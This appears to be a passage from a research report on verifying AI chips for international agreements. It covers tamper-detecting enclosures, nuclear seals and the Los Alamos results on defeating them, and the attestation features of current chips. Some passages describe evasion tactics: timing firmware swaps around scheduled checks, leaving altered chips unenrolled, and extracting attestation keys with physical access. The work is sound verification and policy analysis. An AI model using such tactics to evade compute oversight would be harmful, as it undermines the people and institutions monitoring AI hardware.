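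The American standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of physical security. Level 1 requires little more than production-quality parts, and level 2 requires coatings, seals or locks that show signs of interference. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Anti-Tamper Radio* that from level 3 upwards, a module must detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. Level 4 adds an envelope that detects entry from any direction, and a response to abnormal temperatures and voltages.

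A certificate does not show how small a hole the module can detect. Modules with HP's coarse mesh were certified at both level 3 and level 4 under the previous version of the standard. The only apparent difference was that the level 4 module also erased its keys outside a set temperature range. Petrie and Aarne found four level 4 devices on sale in 2025 and knew of no public break of any of them, but they think states can probably defeat the best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Staat and colleagues cite researchers who got past the tamper detection of two payment terminals and obtained card details and PINs.

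A security module is also easier to protect than an AI chip. An attacker wants the module's keys, so erasing them removes the reason for the attack, whereas an AI chip may still be able to train models without its keys. The owner of a security module normally wants it to stay sealed, but the owner of an AI chip may be the attacker and have thousands of chips to practise on. AI chips also give off more heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, while IBM's module is a PCI Express card, and the slot for such a card supplies at most 75 watts.

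### Enclosures that supply the key

A mesh of this kind needs a battery from the day it leaves the factory. If the battery runs down, the module loses its keys. Cold and vibration in transit can also cause false alarms, so manufacturers typically send such modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

Immler and colleagues designed a cover that needs no battery, because the cover itself is a PUF. Its mesh has many electrodes, and small manufacturing variations give each pair a slightly different capacitance (the ability to store electric charge). Whenever the device starts, a circuit under the cover checks the mesh for broken or touching wires. It then measures the capacitances and combines them with helper data, as other PUFs do, to recover the key that unlocks the device's sensitive data. While the device runs, the circuit keeps checking the mesh and erases the key if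 it detects an intrusion.

If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the capacitances change and the circuit will later derive the wrong key, so nothing has to detect the attack as it happens.

An earlier version, a wrap-around envelope called B-TREPID, needed a custom manufacturing process, but the later covers use ordinary flexible circuit board. Immler and colleagues evaluated 115 of these covers, subjecting some to physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed to detect any hole at least 0.3 mm across and to provide security comparable to level 3, not level 4. They argue that a single 0.3 mm hole would be of little use to an attacker, who would need several, or one 3 to 6 mm across, to do much to the chips underneath.

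Temperature limits how sensitive the cover can be. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a dilemma in which the error correction has to cancel the effects of the environment without also cancelling those of an attack. An AI chip that swings between idle and full power would need a large allowance for temperature changes, which would also help an attacker.

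Deriving a key from an enclosure may take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, whereas an active sensor can respond in milliseconds. The design in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) therefore adds faster detection for use while the device is running.

A coating can protect a single chip in a similar way. In the coating PUF, a forerunner of these covers, sensors on the chip measure a layer of randomly varying material on top of the chip, and damage to the layer destroys the key. Immler and colleagues point out that this design leaves the circuit board exposed and does not address attacks on a running chip. Other researchers proposed an optical coating for whole boards, but it covered only the top. Simpler tamper-evident coatings have no sensors and work without power.

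### Radio waves inside a server

Wrapping a mesh around a whole server is difficult, so Staat and colleagues put two antennas inside the metal case instead. Radio waves reflect off everything in the case on their way from one antenna to the other, and the signal's strength at each frequency depends on where the parts are. The system records this pattern while the server is in a trusted state, then keeps measuring and raises an alarm if the pattern changes by more than a set threshold.

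A robot imitated an attacker's probe by lowering needles through holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system reliably detected a 0.1 mm thick needle inserted at least 16 mm. A harder test ran for ten days on a working Dell server. The researchers varied the server's workload so that the processor temperature changed by more than 20 °C, and they ignored the 30% of frequencies that had fluctuated most during an initial run without tampering. They could distinguish a 1 mm thick needle, inserted 40 mm, from normal operation at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, the number fell to between 90 and 108.

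There were no false alarms only because the researchers set the threshold just high enough to avoid them. They also tested only the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The needle could reach 170 positions, so if the system would have missed it at the 53 outside that part, the coverage was only about two-thirds. More antennas would help, although Staat and colleagues expect the underside of the main circuit board to be hard to protect.

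Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a version of anti-tamper radio that uses a much narrower range of frequencies, because the original could interfere with other radio services. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors, which software can switch individually to change how the waves travel. They tested the system on a desktop computer, with a needle 0.3 mm thick inserted 20 mm deep.

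| Reflectors | Fan | Threshold | False alarms | Insertions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | Off | Set with the fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random settings | On | Set with the fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random settings | On | Raised to allow for the fan | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to cancel the fan | On | Set with the fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned to cancel the fan | On | Raised to allow for the fan | 0% | 23% |

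A single fan made the untuned system almost useless, but tuning the reflectors largely solved the problem. The panel also makes it harder for an attacker to hide an intrusion by transmitting a signal that cancels its effect, because the attacker would need to know the current reflector settings. In simulations, fewer than 10% of attempts without that knowledge succeeded at the best frequencies.

Both experiments used air-cooled computers. A liquid-cooled AI server would have fewer fans to disturb the signal, but the effects of moving coolant and of chips that produce far more heat would need testing.

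### Electrical measurements of boards and packages

Every component on a circuit board draws its power from the same network of wiring. Adding, removing or replacing a component changes the network's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) more at some frequencies than at others. An examiner can therefore look for tampering by comparing a board's impedance across a range of frequencies with that of a genuine board.

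*PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) checks unpowered circuit boards for tampering, using a laboratory instrument and a probe that cost about $20 to make. In one test, the researchers built five genuine copies of a small commercial board and five with three malicious circuits added, and the method separated the two groups perfectly. In another, they replaced the main processors on four of ten more complex boards with recycled chips, and the method identified the changed boards.

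With only five boards in each group, the true detection rate could be as low as 48% and the false-alarm rate as high as 52%. The boards had at most six layers and a few hundred components, so they were much simpler than those that carry AI chips. Zhu and colleagues also exclude changes inside a chip and changes that the attacker reverses before the test.

The method requires genuine boards for comparison. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) calls this requirement a significant challenge and explores whether examiners could do without such boards. A Verifier who distrusts the manufacturer would have the same difficulty as with a reference design, but could at least measure each board before its owner receives it and look for later changes. Because the board is switched off during the measurement, an inspector could use the method on sampled boards before a destructive test.

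The same principle can work from inside the package. AI chips increasingly consist of several pieces of silicon (chiplets) on a shared base (the interposer). *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) used one trusted chiplet to check the others. Small circuits on the trusted chiplet draw current at a series of frequencies, while timing circuits beside them measure the resulting changes in voltage. A change elsewhere in the package affects these readings through the shared power supply, even if the altered circuit is inactive.

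The experiment used a programmable AMD chip with high-bandwidth memory and three programmable chiplets. The sensors detected an increase from 129 to 133 in a design's connections across the interposer. They also detected a hidden circuit for leaking an encryption key and a layout change two chiplets away. A repeat measurement of an unaltered design stayed below the alarm threshold.

However, the researchers imitated tampering by reprogramming the chip rather than drilling or probing it, and they did not report tests at different temperatures. The sensors compare the package with an earlier measurement, so they would miss a Trojan that was already there when that measurement was made. AI chips already in use have no spare reprogrammable circuits for such sensors, so the method would require a new chip design.

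| Method | Smallest change tested successfully | Number of devices | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio (Staat and colleagues) | 0.1 mm needle in an empty box; 1 mm in a server | One box and one server | Continuous, with a battery as backup |
| Radio with reflectors (Shaygan Tabar and colleagues) | 0.3 mm needle, missed at about a quarter of positions | One desktop computer | Continuous, with a battery as backup |
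| Board impedance (Zhu and colleagues) | A few small added chips | Five altered boards in the main test | None in the board |
| On-die impedance (Monfared and colleagues) | Four extra connections | One model of programmable chip | While checking |

### The enclosure proposed for AI chips

The most developed proposal for AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could check that the work followed agreed rules and sign statements about it. Several AI chips could share an enclosure.

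Petrie and Aarne suggest a mesh or radio system to detect a breach, along with sensors for radiation, lasers, unusual voltages and rapid temperature changes. Several sensors could each trigger the response to tampering independently to avoid a single weak point, but each one would also be another source of false alarms.

A breach would erase the secrets on both processors. The designers keep the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Otherwise, a rival state that found a flaw in the firmware might be able to shut down a country's AI chips.

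Several mechanisms could carry out the optional permanent disabling. Manufacturers could add a bank of capacitors to existing designs to send a damaging voltage through the chip. Microscopic fuses throughout the die would be more thorough but would require a new chip design. Petrie and Aarne also mention a heat-producing material on the chip's surface, which they call more experimental. Any mechanism must act before the attacker can disconnect it.

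An enclosure with a PUF could make a destructive mechanism unnecessary by encrypting something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. But all chips of one model might use the same firmware, so a single leaked copy could make every opened chip usable again. Petrie and Aarne note that one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

To make sure that someone notices when a chip has lost its keys, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip send frequent signals that all is well, and that someone investigate any chip that stops sending them. A power cut or a broken network card can also stop the signals, so investigators would need a way to rule these out.

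Petrie and Aarne mention an existing FlexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. The prototype addresses how the guarantee processor might observe the AI chip's work, which is a separate problem from building an enclosure that resists intrusion. They wanted the whole system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027.

### Heat, coolant and cables

The enclosure wall can run between the chip and its cooler, or it can go around both. A wall under the cooler has to conduct heat extremely well. Suppose that 1,200 watts flow evenly through 1,600 mm² of silicon into a plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a typical thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. The temperature difference across the film is the power times the thickness, divided by the conductivity and the area:

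**1,200 × 0.0001 / (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 °C**

The chip would fail long before it got that hot, so the plastic meshes used in existing security modules cannot go there. A layer of silicon of the same thickness would raise the temperature by only about half a degree, but it would need its own sensing circuits. The same calculation applies to a tamper-evident coating on the back of the die.

A wall that also encloses the cooler must still let heat out. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the openings with a metal-coated foam that air can pass through but a straight probe cannot, and using radio waves to check that the foam is intact. In a liquid-cooled system, pipes could pass through a similar barrier. Alternatively, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no pipe would lead from outside to the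 chip.

Data cables also have to pass through the enclosure's wall, and their traffic needs encryption because an attacker can read or alter it outside the enclosure. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic on its fast links to other chips would take computation equivalent to about 3% of its computing power. Encrypting the slower connection to the rest of the server would take 0.5%, and encrypting all traffic with its memory 11%. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead. As a rough guide, they consider a 1–2% increase in total cost a significant burden in ordinary use, or 5% where regulation requires the enclosure.

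These figures are a reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. An enclosure around a whole rack would also contain the fast links between its chips, so only the traffic leaving the rack would need encryption. It could be a standard size and would not need a new design for every model of chip. But a larger enclosure could have flaws in more places, and an attacker who got through it would reach every chip inside.

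### Repair

Repairs are the main objection to sealing a whole rack. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a rack of 72 chips would lose about 1.6 in five years. If failures were independent, four spare chips would give the rack roughly a 97% chance of not running short in that time. If the rate were ten times higher, about 16 chips would fail and sealing the rack would be much less attractive. The hardware faults during the training of Llama 3 suggest that heavy use can cause far more faults than the lower rate implies. Power supplies, network cards and pumps can also fail inside a sealed rack.

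Spare chips also suit some machines better than others. In Nvidia's NVL72, the chips communicate through central switches, so if one breaks, the others can keep working. Google's chips are connected in a grid and pass data through their neighbours, so a single failure complicates the routing.

A radio system has an advantage over a mesh because its owner can open the case, make a repair and record a new reference pattern. A mesh does not allow this once it has been cut. The new pattern is only useful if someone trustworthy has checked the inside of the case first. Otherwise, the owner could install an altered board and record that as normal. Replacing failed chips in a stock of 10 million would require about 45,000 openings a year. If one inspector could supervise 1,000 openings a year, as Shavit assumes for examinations of chips, this would take 45 inspectors, not counting repairs to other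 parts.

### False alarms across a large fleet

A sensor in every enclosure would monitor the whole stock of chips, whereas inspectors examine only a sample, but each sensor could raise false alarms. If 10 million chips were housed in enclosures of four, the number in one tray of an NVL72, there would be 2.5 million enclosures. The table shows how many false alarms their sensors would produce, and the cost if each alarm permanently disabled four chips worth $30,000 apiece.

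| Average time between false alarms in one enclosure | False alarms a year | Chips disabled a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 250,000 | 1 million | $30 billion |
| 1,000 years | 2,500 | 10,000 | $300 million |
| 100,000 years | 25 | 100 | $3 million |

A bank with spare security modules and copies of its keys might accept one false alarm per module every ten years. At the same rate, false alarms would destroy a tenth of the stock of AI chips every year.

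The published experiments are much too small to show that false alarms would be rare enough for AI chips. Even if Staat and colleagues had fixed their threshold in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be consistent with a false alarm every three or four days. To show with 95% confidence that an enclosure averages no more than one false alarm every 1,000 years, a manufacturer would have to run 3,000 enclosures for a year without a single false alarm. The 2.4% false-alarm rate in the experiment with tuned reflectors is per measurement, so taking one measurement a minute would produce about 35 false alarms a day in each computer. Waiting for several alarms in a row before responding would avoid many of these, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a change in fan speed, and it would give an attacker more time.

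False alarms could also hide cheating. To alter 10,000 chips, a Prover would have to open 2,500 enclosures, which equals the annual number of false alarms in the middle row. A Verifier who knew the normal rate would easily notice it double, but the Prover could blame a heatwave or a faulty batch of sensors, so inspectors would need to examine the enclosures. Permanently disabling the chips could make that harder by destroying evidence of what caused the alarm.

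One compromise would be for the chip to respond according to how serious the anomaly is. It could stop signing statements after a minor anomaly until an inspector had examined it, and erase its keys at once if the mesh were broken. This would save many chips, but a careful attacker would try to cause only anomalies that count as minor.

### Storage and transit without power

Chips may spend weeks in transit and longer in a warehouse. Staat and colleagues say that even a temporary loss of power must count as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the monitoring system while it was off. Batteries can prevent such a loss of power, but they take up space and restrict the temperatures that a device can tolerate. The IBM module that Immler and colleagues studied is specified to operate only between 10 and 35 °C.

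The Verifier would also have to decide what should happen when the battery runs out. If a flat battery only erases the keys, a Prover can let it run down, open the enclosure and blame neglect. If a flat battery permanently disables the chip, a delayed shipment could ruin an entire consignment. The problem would be worse for chips in long-term storage, which Baker suggests as an alternative to destroying them, because someone would have to keep replacing the batteries for years without setting off the alarm.

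A PUF enclosure avoids this because it needs no power until the chip starts. But an attacker can work on it undisturbed while it is switched off, so Immler and colleagues accept that their cover must withstand a wider range of attacks than a mesh with a battery. The Verifier could limit the risk by requiring a signed response from every enclosure on arrival and holding back any chip whose enclosure fails to give one. A chip opened in transit would then enter service only if its PUF still produced the right key.

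## What nuclear seals and tags have shown

The experiments on tamper-sensing enclosures lasted days and involved a few devices. Nuclear inspectors have used simpler seals since the 1960s, on containers that may stay closed for years. The IAEA relies on them because it cannot afford to keep inspectors at every store of nuclear material.

### Keeping track of an item between visits

Inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for being able to trust an old measurement without repeating it. They preserve it as follows:

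1. An inspector measures or counts the contents of a container and records the result.
2. The inspector closes the container with a seal that has its own identity, and records what the seal looks like and where it is.
3. Cameras watch the area while no inspector is there.
4. On a later visit, an inspector compares the seal with the record and looks for damage to the container.
5. If the seal and container are intact and the cameras recorded nothing suspicious, the original measurement still stands.

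The seal needs an identity because a Prover could otherwise open the container and attach a new seal. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), inspectors have to examine the seal, the wire that attaches it and the container itself. Someone could cut through the container's wall and weld it shut again without touching the seal, so the agency has a laser system that maps a container's surface and compares it with an earlier map.

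The cameras take pictures at intervals shorter than the fastest possible removal, so that at least two pictures show any item being moved. They work best in storage areas, where few ordinary activities look like theft. If the lights fail, the pictures are inconclusive.

Baker's figure of about 25,000 seals a year is still roughly right. The IAEA verified about 27,900 in 2021 and 26,000 in 2023. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives more than 24,000 seals and nearly 1,400 cameras for 2025.

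### The main types of seal

| Seal | What makes each one unique | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Random scratches and solder smears inside the cap | Cut the wire and take the seal to headquarters in Vienna |
| Field-verifiable passive seal | A pattern etched into the surface | Photograph it on site and compare the pictures with three reference photos |
| COBRA | The pattern of cut fibres in an optical cable | Shine light through the cable and compare the images |
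| Ultrasonic bolt | Metal discs in a random arrangement | Send ultrasound through the bolt and compare the echoes |
| Electronic optical seal | Secret keys | Read its record of openings, on site or remotely |

The metal cap is cheap and simple, but inspectors learn the result of the check only after the seal reaches Vienna. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, note that checking seals in the field would give inspectors results sooner. Wagman (2022), in *Small device, big effect*, describes the replacement, which is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and needs no battery. The IAEA planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually retire the metal cap.

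The electronic seal is the one most like the enclosures proposed for AI chips. It sends a pulse of light around a fibre-optic loop about eight times a second and records the time and length of every opening. A fine wire mesh lines its housing, and the seal erases its keys if it detects an intrusion. The main batteries last two years, and an emergency battery that lasts about ten years reserves enough power to erase the keys.

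The IAEA can also identify some objects without attaching anything to them. It uses a laser to read a uranium cylinder's microscopic surface irregularities, which stay the same even in extreme conditions. Reading a chip's package in a similar way might help inspectors recognise the chip while it is switched off.

### Missile serial numbers and reflective tags

Three treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia had extensive inspections: the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, and START I and New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. The two sides exchanged lists of where their missiles and bombers were and reported when they destroyed any. Each side could make only 10 to 28 inspections a year, depending on the treaty, and its inspectors mostly counted missiles and measured their lengths. Baker reports that a few treaties used serial numbers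 to help detect diverted missiles.

Anyone can copy a serial number, but serial numbers still made cheating harder. An inspector who found a missile with an unlisted number, or away from its listed location, would have evidence of a violation without counting the whole force.

Missiles are also hard to hide. Satellites could photograph them, and the treaties required some to be displayed in the open. At three current or former missile factories, resident monitors watched the exits and needed to inspect only objects large enough to hold a banned missile. Even so, New START dropped this monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Monitoring a chip factory would be harder because an AI chip fits in a bag.

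Engineers also developed weapon tags that are harder to copy than a number. A reflective particle tag contains metallic particles fixed in a random pattern. An inspector lights the tag, photographs the reflections and compares them with a reference image. To copy the tag, a forger would have to position particles precisely enough to produce the same reflections.

The IAEA has used the same idea in its COBRA V seal. The particles are set into the plastic body during moulding, and one photograph records both their reflections and the pattern of optical fibres. The IAEA manual describes the particles as additional security but gives no error rates or results of attempts to copy them. The seal's use shows that random patterns are practical identifiers in the field, but not how well they would resist a state trying to forge them.

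### How quickly seals can be defeated

The best evidence on how well seals resist attack comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, where a team spent years trying to defeat them. The team counted a seal as defeated only if an attacker could open it and then reseal it or replace it with a counterfeit, without the normal inspection detecting anything. Tearing off a seal did not count, because an inspector would notice.

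In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (1995), Johnston, Garcia and Grace defeated all 79 seals they examined, some of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear safeguards. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (1996), Johnston and Garcia extended the work to 94 seals, including three electronic ones, and again defeated them all. By 2006 the team had studied 244 seals in detail. The table gives the results for the fastest attack on each seal, taken from Johnston's *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* (2006).

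| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

These times are for one well-practised person, and becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than thinking of it. None of the attacks needed advanced technology, even against seals used in nuclear applications. Price was a poor guide to security. The most expensive seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds of resistance on average.

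These figures make the evidence that inspectors would have missed the attacks look stronger than it is. The team developed 393 attacks and confirmed 7% of them in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Inspectors failed to detect another 7% in informal tests. For 52%, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users that the attack would work. The team relied on its own judgement for the remaining 34%, because it had no users to test. A few of the untested attacks might therefore have failed against an alert inspector. But a state could practise just as much as the Los Alamos team, and would have more money and time.

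Johnston reports simple and cheap countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, and feasible but more difficult or expensive ones for another 27%. The countermeasures more often involved changing how people installed and inspected the seal than changing the seal itself. Johnston recommends training inspectors on the most likely attacks against the seal they use, with several examples of attacked seals to practise on. Johnston and Garcia add that users should look after seals before installation and after removal, through better procedures for buying, storing and disposing of them.

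Johnston also argues that conventional seals are fundamentally flawed because they must preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives an attacker time to erase the evidence or replace the seal. The proposed alternative is an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds information from the start and destroys it when someone tampers. Inspectors check that the information is still there, so the attacker has no evidence to remove. The IAEA's electronic seal and the proposed chip enclosures use the same principle when they erase their keys. The Los Alamos team built nearly two dozen prototypes, but Johnston's article gives no results of attacks on them.

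### Seals as one layer among several

The Los Alamos results do not show that someone could empty an IAEA store in 43 seconds. The attacker would also have to reach the container without appearing on camera, move what is often a heavy load, and leave a forged seal that passes the agency's examination. Seals that passed a quick field check might fail a laboratory comparison with the original images, so the quality of the examination matters as much as the design of the seal.

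The IAEA has an independent body assess every authorised sealing system for vulnerabilities. Where material is difficult to reach, the agency often covers a possible diversion route with two devices that fail in different ways, such as two types of seal or a seal and a camera. It deploys about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, typically together with metal cap seals to protect against a flaw in either type.

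Seals are of no use until an inspector can examine them, as events in Iran show. After the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) had access to only one safeguarded facility, the Bushehr power plant, up to early September. A year after the attacks, the agency still had no information on the country's stock of enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether material was missing. Before the conflict, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Intact seals could help the agency trust its old records again.

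### Baker's reading of the track record

Baker looked for violations that nuclear inspectors had missed. In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility covered by the IAEA's standard agreements. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities while they had such agreements, and inspectors did not find them. The agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

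The standard agreements were meant to check declared material, and some negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find anything hidden. After Iraq came close to building a weapon in the early 1990s, governments created the Additional Protocol, which requires states to report more activities and lets inspectors visit almost any location. Baker found no major failure under the protocol, but also found that only one state, Iran, had apparently pursued weapons while subject to it. The IAEA found traces of undeclared nuclear activity there.

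Finding hidden sites remains difficult. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material or activities. In November 2026, The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment site in Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material.

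The missile treaties also provide few test cases. Baker finds one allegation of a serious secret violation of the three treaties with extensive inspections. The United States claimed that Russia had developed and tested a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring, especially by satellites and other remote methods, was adequate.

Baker concludes that the strongest widely used system for each type of treaty has had no known major failure, but notes that each faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If a system had detected three attempts out of three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 29%. Some violations may also have gone undiscovered, though Baker gives reasons to doubt that there were many: states often want others to know about their weapons, and new governments sometimes reveal old programmes.

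This record provides even less information about seals. States may have left sealed material alone because they feared detection, or because using a secret site was easier. If the second explanation is right, strong seals on registered AI chips would encourage a Prover to acquire unregistered ones, and the Verifier would need other ways to find them.

### How far the comparison applies to chips

AI chips are far more numerous than sealed nuclear containers. If 10 million chips were sealed in enclosures of four, checking every seal once a year would take about 100 times as many checks as the IAEA makes. One seal per rack of 72 chips would mean about 139,000 seals, nearly six times the number the IAEA checks. The Verifier could check a sample instead. Sampling suits chips better than plutonium because the IAEA considers 8 kg of plutonium enough for a weapon, whereas a serious violation with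 chips would probably involve thousands of them.

Checking a sample of seals is useful only if inspectors can recognise one that someone has attacked. Suppose a Prover wanted to alter 10,000 chips in 2,500 enclosures, each with a seal no better than the average one tested at Los Alamos. Defeating all the seals would take one practised person about 58 hours and cost around $1,600. Altering the chips would take far longer, so ordinary seals would add almost nothing to the time and money needed to cheat. An enclosure that erases its keys should be much harder to defeat, but it would need the same sort of hostile testing before anyone relied on it.

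Chips are also harder to track than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. An AI chip emits no radiation and may pass through several private owners, any of whom could break the seal before the next inspection.

Repairs are a greater problem, because technicians regularly open AI servers, whereas IAEA seals often stay closed for months or years. A planned Swedish store for nuclear waste may be a better comparison, because its operators will have to seal and unseal transport casks almost daily for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* explains that the IAEA lets operators apply seals or remove them, but not both, so at least one end of the journey would need inspectors continuously present. Under the same rule, an inspector would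 have to unseal an AI data centre's rack before a repair, but the owner could reseal it afterwards.

An electronic seal could reduce this burden by recording the time of each opening, so inspectors could review only the camera footage from those times. But a camera may not show which component a technician replaced inside a server, even if it can show a heavy cask leaving storage.

An intact seal would also show less about a chip than it does about nuclear material. If a can of plutonium was full when an inspector sealed it and nobody has opened it, the plutonium is still there. But someone can change a chip's firmware over a network without opening its enclosure, so an intact seal would be evidence only against physical alteration. Inspectors would also have to establish that the required features were present and working before the enclosure was sealed.

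When a seal on nuclear material breaks, inspectors can usually weigh the container, measure its radiation or take a sample. There is no comparably quick way to confirm that an AI chip still has its required features. Inspectors at the Swedish store face a similar difficulty, because they cannot measure the waste again once it is underground. If a seal on a rack of AI chips broke without explanation, the Verifier might have to choose between trusting the owner's account and taking every chip in the rack out of use.

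## What has happened to AI chips in use

Data-centre chips already on sale have private keys, signed firmware and, in some cases, attestation. Their makers added these features mainly to protect customers' data and software, not to let an outside inspector check on the customer. Smugglers, repairers and cryptocurrency miners have interfered with chips, boards and labels for money, and their methods give some idea of which protections withstand tampering.

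### Identity features in current products

From the H100 onwards, Nvidia gives each data-centre chip a private key during manufacture and certifies the matching public key. The chip checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, and it can sign measurements of the firmware it is running. *NVIDIA Attestation*, an online summary of the company's documentation, lists separate services for checking these measurements, supplying the reference values and reporting the status of certificates. If a key leaks, Nvidia can revoke its certificate, but only after someone discovers the leak. A Verifier who consults the status service will then reject any device that uses the key.

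Other makers divide these functions differently. AMD's documentation for its Linux driver describes a security processor that validates firmware before loading it into other parts of the chip. The driver can report an identifier that stays the same when the chip is moved to another computer. Huawei's management software can read an identifier from the die of its Ascend AI chips. On their own, these identifiers are no stronger than the burned-in serial numbers in Shavit's proposal.

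Google puts a separate security chip, Titan, in its servers. Each Titan receives its own keys in the factory, and Google records them in a registry. Titan checks the first firmware the server runs at start-up and gives the server an identity that it can prove with a signature. That identity belongs to the server as a whole, so an inspector could not tell from it alone whether someone had replaced one of the AI chips inside.

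### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's software for monitoring large numbers of data-centre processors. The company announced it in December 2025, and Converge Digest (2026), a technology news site, dates its general release to May 2026. It is free, and Nvidia describes it as opt-in.

The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data on power use, temperature, errors and network links to Nvidia's cloud service. It can also request an integrity check, daily or on demand. According to Nvidia, the agent collects signed measurements from the chip and sends them to the attestation service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware. The owner then sees whether each chip passed or failed.

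Shavit's scheme needs something similar, because chips may have to prove well before an inspection that they are running the required logging firmware. Nvidia says it drew on its experience of running hundreds of thousands of its own processors, so collecting data from a fleet of that size is already practical. A pass, however, answers only some of a Verifier's questions:

| Question | What a pass covers |
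|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia chip? | Yes, if nobody has extracted or misused the key |
| Is it running approved firmware? | Yes, at the moment of the check |
| Was it running approved firmware yesterday afternoon? | No |
| Does it have the features that a rule requires? | Only if Nvidia's reference values include them |
| Has anyone altered the circuits without changing the measurements? | No |
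| Are all the owner's chips enrolled? | No |

The integrity check also leaves out older chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but offers attestation only on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper chips can produce signed attestations, so a Verifier could still check them with other software.

A greater problem is that the owner runs the agent. The service is meant for a company that wants to find faulty or badly configured machines, which has no reason to deceive itself. But a Prover could choose not to enroll altered chips, and the Verifier would notice only by comparing the enrolled chips with a chip registry. If the Prover knew when the daily check would run, it could restore the approved firmware for an hour and use the altered version for the other 23. To prevent this, the Verifier would have to send its own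 requests at random times.

Gaps in the monitoring data could help inspectors decide which chips to examine more closely. Changing a chip's firmware normally interrupts its work, and physically altering it would probably keep it offline for hours or days. Repairs also cause gaps, so a gap would not prove tampering. Someone other than the Prover would have to keep the record and check that the agent was sending true data.

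Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so anyone can see what it collects. Nvidia's service still determines whether a chip passes, using Nvidia's reference values. A rival state could do the comparison itself, but would have to trust Nvidia for the values and the certificates.

The software may also help owners find their chips, as TechSpot reports that the software's dashboard shows where processors are located. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. As long as the service is optional, a smuggler can avoid it by not installing the agent.

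### Published weaknesses in attestation

Research published in 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD processors, and could then defeat the attestation of Nvidia chips in such servers. The processor makers replied that they had not designed the products to resist physical attacks of this kind.

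That answer may satisfy a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's owner not to interfere with the hardware. Under an agreement on AI chips, however, the owner is the Prover, the party that a Verifier would need to guard against. The experiments are therefore relevant to such an agreement, and they required far fewer resources than a state has.

The keys came from the servers' main processors, not from the AI chips, but they are still relevant because a remote Verifier needs to know which machine an AI chip is attached to. A genuine chip can give a correct signature while a dishonest server misrepresents how the chip is being used. An inspector could avoid this problem by connecting the chip directly to trusted equipment, but that would require a visit or a shipment.

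### Real chips with false papers and labels

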